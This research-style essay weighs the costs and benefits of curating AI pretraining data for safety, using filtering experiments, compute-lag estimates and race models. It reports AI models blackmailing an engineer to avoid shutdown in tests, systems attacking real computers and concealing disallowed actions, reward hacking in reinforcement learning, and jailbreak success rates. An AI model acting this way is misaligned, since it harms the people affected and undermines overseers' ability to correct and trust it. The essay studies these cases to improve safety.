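| AI discussion removed | 48% | 53% | 83% | 65% | 35% |
| Good text throughout | 45% | 51% | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| Good text in the last tenth | 47% | 47% | 83% | 58% | 37% |
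| Good text in the last 1 percent | 47% | 47% | 83% | 63% | 36% |

*Alignment Pretraining* describes this as a minimal safety tax, which seems generous. Yang and colleagues lost only 1.7 points, admittedly on different tests, when they cut a corpus to about a tenth of its size. However, the budget for *Alignment Pretraining* allowed only one run per condition, so some of the drop may be chance. It seems unlikely that half a billion tokens of stories and articles erased enough knowledge to lower the MMLU score by 6 points. *Alignment Pretraining* also notes that the original web collection had been tuned on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. A better mixture could well reduce the loss, but nobody has demonstrated one at this scale.

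The good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained models on narrowly bad behaviour.

### How removing bad text can backfire

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They used a tool built for moderating online comments to score documents for insults, profanity and threats, and deleted those that scored above various thresholds. Models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at recognising toxic writing, even after fine-tuning for that task. Heavy filtering would therefore be a poor choice for a model meant to moderate a forum.

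The toxicity filters also hurt performance on unrelated questions. The strictest one removed 39 percent of the web corpus and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues say the smaller amount of text may be responsible. But a quality filter that removed 54 percent of the same corpus raised performance by 0.7 percent, so the choice of text must matter too. Removing the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores raised performance by 1.7 percent, and models trained with this kind of reverse filter were the best at recognising toxicity.

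Part of the explanation may be that toxicity doesn't reliably indicate poor writing. Of the sources Longpre and colleagues examined, books contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored highly for quality. A committee that applied a strict rule against offensive language to a library of approved books would exclude a good deal of serious literature.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Their reasoning starts from how a model represents concepts, which is roughly as directions in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept i as

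E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept is completely separate, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, rare patterns overlapped more with the others, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training text, then, suppressing it may also disturb unrelated abilities.

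They tested this by trying several ways to make the finished models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
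| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After every treatment in the table, it was less toxic, with little difference in loss. Steering helped most when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the corpus and helped less at higher shares. Under strong steering, the 4chan model was also less toxic, but its loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, so part of that improvement may come from worse writing. Strong steering reduced the success rate of 200 prompts designed to break the safeguards to 38.5 percent in the 4chan model and 46 percent in the clean one, a difference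 that could be due to chance.

*Alignment Pretraining* contains a similar result. After later training, the model pretrained with added examples of bad AI behaviour chose misaligned actions less often than the model pretrained on unfiltered data. But when the researchers added those examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm could persist, so adding bad text is risky for a developer who can't test the finished model thoroughly.

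These findings apply to behaviour that developers want a model to recognise and avoid, and they may not hold for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, where models trained without medical tokens were easier to teach to refuse medical questions. A model can understand insults and still be polite, but a weapons filter is meant to leave the model unable to help.

### Documents about good conduct for Claude

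The experiments so far used small models, but Anthropic has tried a version of the same idea on Claude. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not prepare it to act on its own with software tools. They argue that in such situations Claude fell back on expectations formed in pretraining, including from science fiction about disobedient machines. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

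Researchers continued training a model on documents that a language model had written in the style of ordinary pretraining text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Others were stories about AI systems acting well. With a large, carefully made set of documents, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. One group of about 12,000 stories came to 30 million tokens, roughly a millionth of DeepSeek's training run. In separate runs on a smaller model, the improvements from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

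Training on the reasons for good behaviour reduced misbehaviour more than training on examples alone. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined temptations much like those in the tests, and misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A different set of transcripts, in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas, did as well with 3 million tokens as the test-like transcripts did with 85 million. It also produced better behaviour in a separate, broader audit. The moral education articles in *Safety Pretraining* may help for the same reason.

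Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic had by then used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem.

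This is probably the best argument for controlling the whole corpus. If later training covers only some situations, a model's behaviour in the others may depend on what it learned in pretraining, so a developer would want all of that to be good. But a curated corpus would also leave some situations uncovered, and the model that Maini and colleagues trained only on safe documents handled harmful requests badly.

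### What full restriction has been shown to add

No published experiment shows that a small, fully approved corpus produces better behaviour than a large corpus enriched with good text. In the closest comparisons, enriched corpora did better than filtered ones. In *Safety Pretraining*, attacks succeeded 20.0 percent of the time with the enriched corpus, compared with 43.8 percent with the filtered one. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time with the enriched corpus, compared with 31 percent with the filtered one. Both filtered corpora were large. Phi-1.5, the nearest thing to a test of a small corpus, failed 40 percent of its toxicity prompts.

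A developer could enrich a small corpus too, by adding refusals, moral education and stories about well-behaved AI to the approved books. The evidence suggests that the corpus should also include accounts of cruelty and deceit, with enough context to show what is wrong with them. Dearnaley reached a similar conclusion by argument and chose to keep depictions of human vices in the proposed synthetic corpus.

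The other reasons for restriction still stand. Good examples don't remove dangerous knowledge. A topic filter can remove much of it, but neither method makes a large corpus easier to audit. A small corpus is easier to audit, but no experiment has measured how much safer that makes the finished model.

Measuring the effect on behaviour would be affordable. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost $60,000 at $3 an hour. For a few times that amount, researchers could train one model on repeated passes over 100 billion approved tokens and another on ordinary web text, adding the same good examples to both datasets and giving both models identical later training.

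## Converting the cost into compute and months of delay

Effective compute is the compute an unrestricted model would need to match a restricted one. It is more useful than a count of effective tokens for estimating how far behind its rivals a restricted model would be, because a shortfall in compute converts into time if we know how fast the industry is progressing. The estimate below is an original calculation from published formulas and measurements, and some of its assumptions could be wrong by a large factor.

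### From unique tokens to compute

At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, so the rule for training compute becomes

C = 6ND = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

Substituting a corpus's effective data for D gives its approximate effective compute. Because compute scales with the square of D, a tenth as much text is equivalent to a hundredth as much compute.

For 100 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff's 2023 formula has a ceiling of 1.64 trillion effective tokens, however often the developer repeats the text. Measurements by Chai and Xiong suggest a much lower figure. Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, 5.6 for 1 billion and 6.1 for 1.5 billion, close to the point where a repeated token is worth half a fresh one. At 5.5 epochs, a 100-billion-token corpus would supply 450 billion repeated tokens worth 225 billion fresh ones, for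 a total of 325 billion effective tokens. Chai and Xiong's best runs used 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, so the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suits repeated text too.

The unrestricted model in the comparison uses 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, according to Kaplan. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, cites a clarification from Anthropic that Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26, and works through a case in which Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26.

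### From compute to time

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. A shortfall in compute therefore corresponds to a lag of

years = ln(10^26 / effective compute) / ln(6)

| Unique tokens | Basis | Effective tokens | Effective compute | Shortfall | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
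| 100 billion | 2023 formula, ceiling | 1.64 trillion | 8 × 10^23 | 120-fold | 2.7 years |
| 100 billion | 2026 measurements | 325 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 3,200-fold | 4.5 years |
| 1 trillion | 2023 formula, ceiling | 16.4 trillion | 8 × 10^25 | 1.2-fold | 6 weeks |
| 1 trillion | 2026 measurements | 3.25 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 32-fold | 1.9 years |

A library of a million books would put a developer years behind, while one of ten million might put it only weeks behind. To avoid any lag, a developer would need the equivalent of about 18 trillion fresh tokens. This would require 1.1 trillion unique tokens (11 million books) at the older formula's ceiling, or 5.6 trillion (56 million books) based on the newer measurements. Training on Common Corpus, which has 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text, would cause no lag according to the older formula and a lag of about 14 months according to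 the newer measurements.

The ceiling is optimistic because it assumes endless repetition. Sixteen epochs over 100 billion tokens give a lag of 3.2 years, compared with 2.7 at the ceiling. Using other teams' values for the formula's constant, the lag at the ceiling would be between 1.9 and 3.4 years.

However, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter could make the estimate too pessimistic, because a developer with spare compute could train a much larger model on the same text. In the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, an infinitely large model trained on 1.64 trillion effective tokens would match an unrestricted model that used about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which cuts the lag to 14 months. No ordinary training recipe would reach that limit. Lovelace and colleagues explain that Muennighoff's full law also discounts parameters beyond the number that the unique tokens can support,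 and their own experiments show larger models overfitting sooner.

A lag of 2.7 years doesn't mean the restricted developer would reach today's frontier in 2.7 years. It has spare compute but too little text, so algorithms that only save compute are of little use. To keep up with a sixfold yearly saving in compute, it would have to get about 2.4 times as much out of the same text every year.

### How far the estimate moves

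The next table shows how many months the restricted model would lag when each assumption changes on its own.

| Changed assumption | 100 billion tokens, 2023 ceiling | 100 billion tokens, 2026 measurements | 1 trillion tokens, 2023 ceiling | 1 trillion tokens, 2026 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 54 | 1 | 23 |
| Training extracts five times as much from the text | 11 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
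| Better text saves 4.7 times the compute | 22 | 44 | 0 | 13 |
| Rivals used 3 × 10^26 operations | 40 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| Rivals used 10^25 operations | 17 | 39 | 0 | 8 |
| Rivals' compute also grows fourfold a year | 18 | 30 | 1 | 13 |
| Progress is 7.1 times as fast | 5 | 8 | under 1 | 3 |

Data efficiency affects the estimate more than any other factor the developer controls. The fivefold gain comes from the strong weight decay and ensembles used by Kim and colleagues, and it is worth a 25-fold gain in compute because compute scales with the square of data in the formula. With this gain, the estimate based on the 2026 measurements almost exactly matches the estimate based on the 2023 ceiling without it. Applying the gain to the ceiling as well gives a lag of 11 months, but this probably counts some of the benefit twice, because the ceiling already assumes that a model can extract everything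 useful from repeated text.

The 4.7-fold saving from better text comes from the benchmark-matching experiments and is generous, because rivals select their text too.

The comparison with 10^25 operations is more relevant to a developer competing with open-weight models, since DeepSeek used about that much for V4-Pro. All these comparisons slightly overstate how capable the rivals' models are, because rivals train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter and so get a little less out of their training compute.

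Growth in rivals' compute means that the frontier passed the restricted model's level more recently, but also that the gap widens faster. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. Combined with the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the growth in compute makes effective compute grow 24-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained on 100 billion tokens would be comparable, in its pretraining, to the best models of between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

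But the restricted developer can't use that growth. If rivals quadruple their compute each year and both sides benefit equally from better algorithms, the lag lengthens by about five months a year. A developer that accepted an 18-month lag at the start would be almost two years behind by the time it released its next model.

It isn't clear that single training runs will keep growing at that rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. In that case the gap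 in compute might stop growing, and rivals would pull ahead through better algorithms instead.

Some of those algorithms may not help a small-corpus model much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs a lot but small ones little or not at all. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that the best model for 100 billion tokens would take only about 10^23 operations to train, a thousandth of the 10^26 in the comparison. If the sixfold yearly gain partly depends on scale, the true lag is longer than the table suggests.

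### The recent acceleration in loss

The last row of the table is based on pretraining losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The AI evaluation organisation METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute had sped up by the same factor, every lag in the base estimate would be a seventh as long, and the lag for a million-book corpus would be five to eight months instead of several years.

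That is probably much too fast a rate to use. METR's range for the acceleration is four to ten times, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of capability did not speed up to match. There is also a more ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. Averaged over the whole period since GPT-3.5, METR's two lines give a rate of about 0.047 a year, roughly double the earlier rate.

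Anthropic's figures support the more modest reading. According to 机器之心, the loss of its released models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, then to 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September. The rate was about 0.02 a year both before and after April. Anthropic's strongest unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, and including it raises the rate since April to about 0.04 a year. A doubled rate would halve the lag for a 100-billion-token corpus to between 16 and 27 months. The two companies test on different text, so only the changes within each series are comparable.

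A shorter lag would not make the restricted model more capable. When progress speeds up, rivals gain more each month, so a developer five months behind could lack as much capability as one three years behind at the old rate.

### Topic filtering on the same scale

Topic filtering delays progress by weeks rather than years. The strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used against bioweapons knowledge removed 8.42 percent of documents. If those documents contained the same share of the tokens and the developer did not replace them, effective compute would fall by about 16 percent, which is equivalent to losing five weeks of progress.

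In practice the developer would fill the gap by repeating a little of the remaining text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Chai and Xiong found that a second-epoch token is worth at least 0.87 of a fresh one, which reduces the loss of effective data to about 1 percent and the lag to four or five days. Running the filter took 0.83 percent of the training compute, or less than two days of progress. For a run the size of DeepSeek's, filtering would take about 0.05 percent of the compute, or a few hours of progress.

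By the same formula, the slowdowns that Rathi and Radford measured on medical text, the forget domain, correspond to lags of 1.9 years for document filtering (about 30-fold) and 4.9 years for token filtering (about 7,000-fold). A corpus of 100 billion approved tokens would put a model about that far behind in every subject, including harmless ones.

These lags are averages over general text. A filtered model could lag much further on vaccine research, while a model trained on an approved library might hardly lag at all on subjects the library covers well.

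### What reinforcement learning adds

The estimate leaves out progress made after pretraining, which has recently been substantial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the improvement over that period came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A developer whose pretraining loss stopped falling could therefore still make a great deal of progress.

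Kaplan's comparison shows how large the effect can be. 机器之心 reproduces the scores below. They come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
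| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Ranking the two by pretraining loss would wrongly put GPT-4.5 first.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that about half of the progress in open-weight reasoning models came from something other than lower loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov fitted a line to 19 of these models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

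If this holds for restricted developers, one whose loss never improved would still advance at about half the speed of its rivals, falling another six months behind each year. This is close to the estimate of five months a year based on growing compute, although the two calculations use different data. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend applies to the leading closed models, or to developers that can improve only through later training.

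Rivals also use reinforcement learning, so it doesn't close the gap by itself. It may widen the gap, since models with lower pretraining loss gained more from reinforcement learning in the chess and mathematics experiments.

Relying heavily on reinforcement learning could also undermine the purpose of the restriction. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in any one's reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards small base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated audits, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the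 model most aware that it was being tested. Still, a developer who curates the corpus for safety and then uses reinforcement learning to make up for the weak base model might end up with a less safe system than before.

### Extrapolating the laws

Both estimates of effective data extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind them. The largest model in Chai and Xiong's main grid has 361 million parameters. If model size scales in proportion to the corpus, their best model for a trillion unique tokens would have about 330 billion parameters, some 900 times as many. Muennighoff's runs were bigger, but none used a trillion unique tokens.

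The direction of the error is hard to guess. Yan and colleagues found signs that larger datasets tolerate more repetition, which would shorten the lag. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so a careful developer should get better results than they did. But all these studies drew their small corpora from ordinary web text or other broad collections. A library of approved books would leave out whole areas of text, and neither formula accounts for that loss. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens trained with the best current methods, a lag of one to three years seems more likely than 4.5, but experiments at that scale could easily change this estimate.

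### The cost of vetting text

The compute estimate leaves out the money and time needed to vet the text. At five hours a book, reading a million books, or about 100 billion tokens, takes 5 million hours. If reviewers earn $30 an hour, that costs $150 million, and reading a trillion tokens costs $1.5 billion. Specialists who could recognise a dangerous step in a chemistry paper would charge several times more, and having a second reviewer read each book would double the cost.

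The pretraining runs in *Alignment Pretraining* performed about 10^18 operations per GPU-hour. At that rate and $3 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $260 million, while the 10^23-operation model that suits a 100-billion-token corpus costs under $300,000. Human reviewers would therefore cost over 500 times as much as training the model. A leading company could still afford them, because $1.5 billion is about two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, according to You's figures.

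Finding the reviewers would be harder. Reading ten million books in a year would take 25,000 people working full time. If training had to wait for them to finish, the delay would be a year, far longer than the six-week lag in the most favourable estimate for a trillion tokens. The developer could avoid most of the wait by reviewing text continuously, but reviewers would always approve the newest material last.

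Language models could do the same reading for very little money. A model that uses 49 billion parameters per token, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, needs about 10^11 operations to read each token. At the same rate and price, it could read a trillion tokens for about $260,000, or several times that if it also wrote out its reasons. People could then check a sample of its decisions. The developer could afford to vet the several trillion tokens needed to avoid a lag, but the safety of the corpus would depend on decisions made by a model that was itself trained on the unrestricted web.

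## When competition would defeat a costly restriction

A developer that trained only on a million approved books would probably fall years behind its rivals. The usual objection to such an expensive safety measure is that everyone else would route around it. The argument has four steps:

1. At equal compute, a restricted model is weaker than an unrestricted one.
2. Companies, consumers and states prefer stronger models.
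3. They can get unrestricted models elsewhere.
4. Therefore, a restriction changes which developer leads, but not which models exist.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of small corpora but barely true of topic filters, which set a developer back by a few days. The argument is therefore weak when a developer removes only bioweapons text.

There is good evidence for the second premise, though buyers don't always want the strongest model. The newsletter Interconnects describes a split market, in which many people still pay for the most intelligent model, while open models cut costs sharply once they can do a given task. A restricted model could do badly in both halves, because it would be too weak for the hardest tasks and would compete with cheap open-weight models on the easier ones. Users may also resent a restriction, as many users of the image generator Stable Diffusion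 2 did.

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" automated AI development and asking the US government to support an international effort to pace it, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. States face similar pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

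The third premise is currently true. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Moonshot's own service charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On one widely used capability index, the model scored 55 in October, behind Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

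Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't entirely follow. The conclusion is most convincing for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will give it, so a restriction by the leading developer protects the public only until an unrestricted model catches up. If the main danger is instead that a very capable model will act against its developers' wishes, it matters a great deal who leads, because a well-behaved leading model could make the world safer even if worse-behaved models were only a few months behind.

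Leaders also influence what their followers can build. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that slower progress in the US would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. A restriction that held back the leader could therefore delay some unrestricted models. But this effect is limited for a corpus restriction, since followers can still train on the web.

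### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and as good as the team's own success when e = 0.

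Teams are more tempted to drop precautions when µ is small, because a weaker team can then easily overtake a stronger one by taking more risk. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that dropping precautions gains little.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing. Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

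s = µ/(e × n)

up to the maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

The other two cases give teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The maximum is again 1 in both cases.

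The table applies these formulas to µ = 2 and shows the probability of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has less room for caution. But when µ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if all teams know one another's capabilities than if each knows only its own. With two teams and µ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with full information and 78 percent with private information.

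Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take large risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

AI developers today are probably closest to the full-information case, since benchmarks show roughly how capable every released model is. In that case, the leader's safety level equals its lead when enmity is 1 and can be twice its lead when enmity is 0.5, because a less hostile rival is less willing to risk a disaster to overtake the leader.

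In the same model, a leader that alone adopts a restriction lowering its capability by a fixed amount t stays in front if its lead is larger than t. With n teams, this happens with probability (1 − t/µ)^n. If t is a tenth of the full range of capability, µ, the leader stays in front 81 percent of the time with two teams, 59 percent with five and 35 percent with ten.

Some of the model's assumptions fit a data restriction poorly. It assumes that every unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, but a topic filter makes a model safer with almost no loss of capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little reward, and topic filtering looks like one of them. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas several AI companies can make money at once and the leader can change with every release.

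Later economic models replace the single score with a trade-off between growth and existential risk. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a society decides how much risk to accept in return for growth from AI. Extensions of this approach add competing developers, who gain more from being first than second. Even a developer that isn't hostile to its rivals then has a reason to accept more risk than a benevolent planner would, because it receives the prize for winning while everyone shares the danger.

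### How large a penalty uses up a lead

A developer with a lead can give up some of it for safety. How much depends on how far ahead the developer is and how fast the field is moving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lead by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the beginning of September.

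At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the largest affordable compute penalty is

break-even penalty = 6^(lead in days / 365)

For 93 days, this comes to a factor of about 1.6. The leader stays ahead of the best open-weight model only if a restriction reduces its effective compute by less than that.

The threshold depends on which lead we use:

| Lead | Length | Break-even penalty |
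|---|---|---|
| Over Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the day its weights came out | 64 days | 1.4-fold |
| Over Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | 93 days | 1.6-fold |
| Over open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 1.8-fold |
| Over Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | 2.4-fold |
| Over open-weight models, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 3.3- to 4.5-fold |

The average of four months comes from the research group Epoch AI. The last row comes from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks. It found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions, but only 4 to 6 months on public ones, so public tests may understate the lead. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more room than public results indicate.

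Even the largest of these thresholds is far below the penalty for training on a million books, which is 120-fold on the optimistic estimate and 3,200-fold on the pessimistic one. For ten million books, the estimates run from 1.2-fold to 32-fold, so it is unclear whether a leader restricted to that corpus would keep its lead. The penalty for a topic filter is at most about 1.2-fold, so a leader using one would keep its lead.

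The threshold implies a minimum corpus size. A 1.6-fold compute penalty is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the effective data. A developer competing with models trained on 10^26 operations would need the equivalent of about 14.5 trillion fresh tokens to stay level with the best open-weight model. That would take 9 million books if repetition works as well as the older formula predicts, or 45 million based on the newer measurements.

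Faster progress raises the threshold, because a three-month lead then represents more compute. If the yearly gain in efficiency were twice as large on a logarithmic scale, a 93-day lead would be equivalent to having 2.5 times the compute. At 7.1 times the old rate, which is METR's estimate for the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the same lead would be equivalent to 26 times the compute. The compute penalty of a million-book corpus would still exceed the threshold.

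This calculation probably makes the restricted developer's position look better than it is, for two reasons. First, it applies to a developer in the lead, and most developers aren't. On the index that Willison cites, OpenAI and Google had no lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so any penalty would have put their models further behind it. Second, the lag from using a small corpus grows over time. If rivals' growing compute adds about five months to the lag each year, that increase alone would eliminate a 93-day lead in just over seven months.

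However, the penalty applies only to pretraining, so a developer that was unusually good at later training could accept a penalty larger than 1.6-fold, as long as its rivals didn't soon become as good at it.

### Restricting only the models that do risky work

Supporters of costly safety measures reply that developers needn't pay the cost on everything they do. If a fraction f of a system's work needs treatment that costs m times as much as usual, the overall cost is

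1 + f(m − 1)

times the normal amount. Treatment that costs 100 times as much, applied to one task in a thousand, raises the total by only about 10 percent. If one task in a hundred needs it, the total roughly doubles, so the developer has to be good at identifying the tasks that matter most.

A company could apply this idea to training data by training a small model on approved text alongside its ordinary one. It might use the restricted model to approve changes to other AI systems or to decide who may handle dangerous material. A leading company could afford to vet the text and train the model.

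Spending more on a weak model doesn't necessarily make it good enough. A model several years behind might not understand the work it is supposed to check, especially if that work is designed to mislead it. One trained only on wholesome text might also be bad at recognising deceit, much as models trained on heavily filtered text were bad at recognising toxicity. A restricted model seems more useful for simple decisions with serious consequences, such as whether a request needs human approval.

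Restricting only the supervisor's training data also leaves the ordinary model unchanged, so if that model can give instructions for making a weapon, the supervisor can only try to block them. Topic filtering instead makes every model worse at one subject but hardly any worse at the rest. Filtering out virology, for example, might lead virologists to switch to a rival, but most customers would have no reason to.

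### Buyers, recruits and negative taxes

A restricted developer might also attract customers who care about safety, such as banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a similar strategy for the whole industry, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Companies would compete to be the safest instead of cutting corners to win.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's follow-up essay, which uses recruitment as an example of how competition can spread responsible practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The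 bigger criticism is that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, so it pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be safer, and its own standards may still be far too low.

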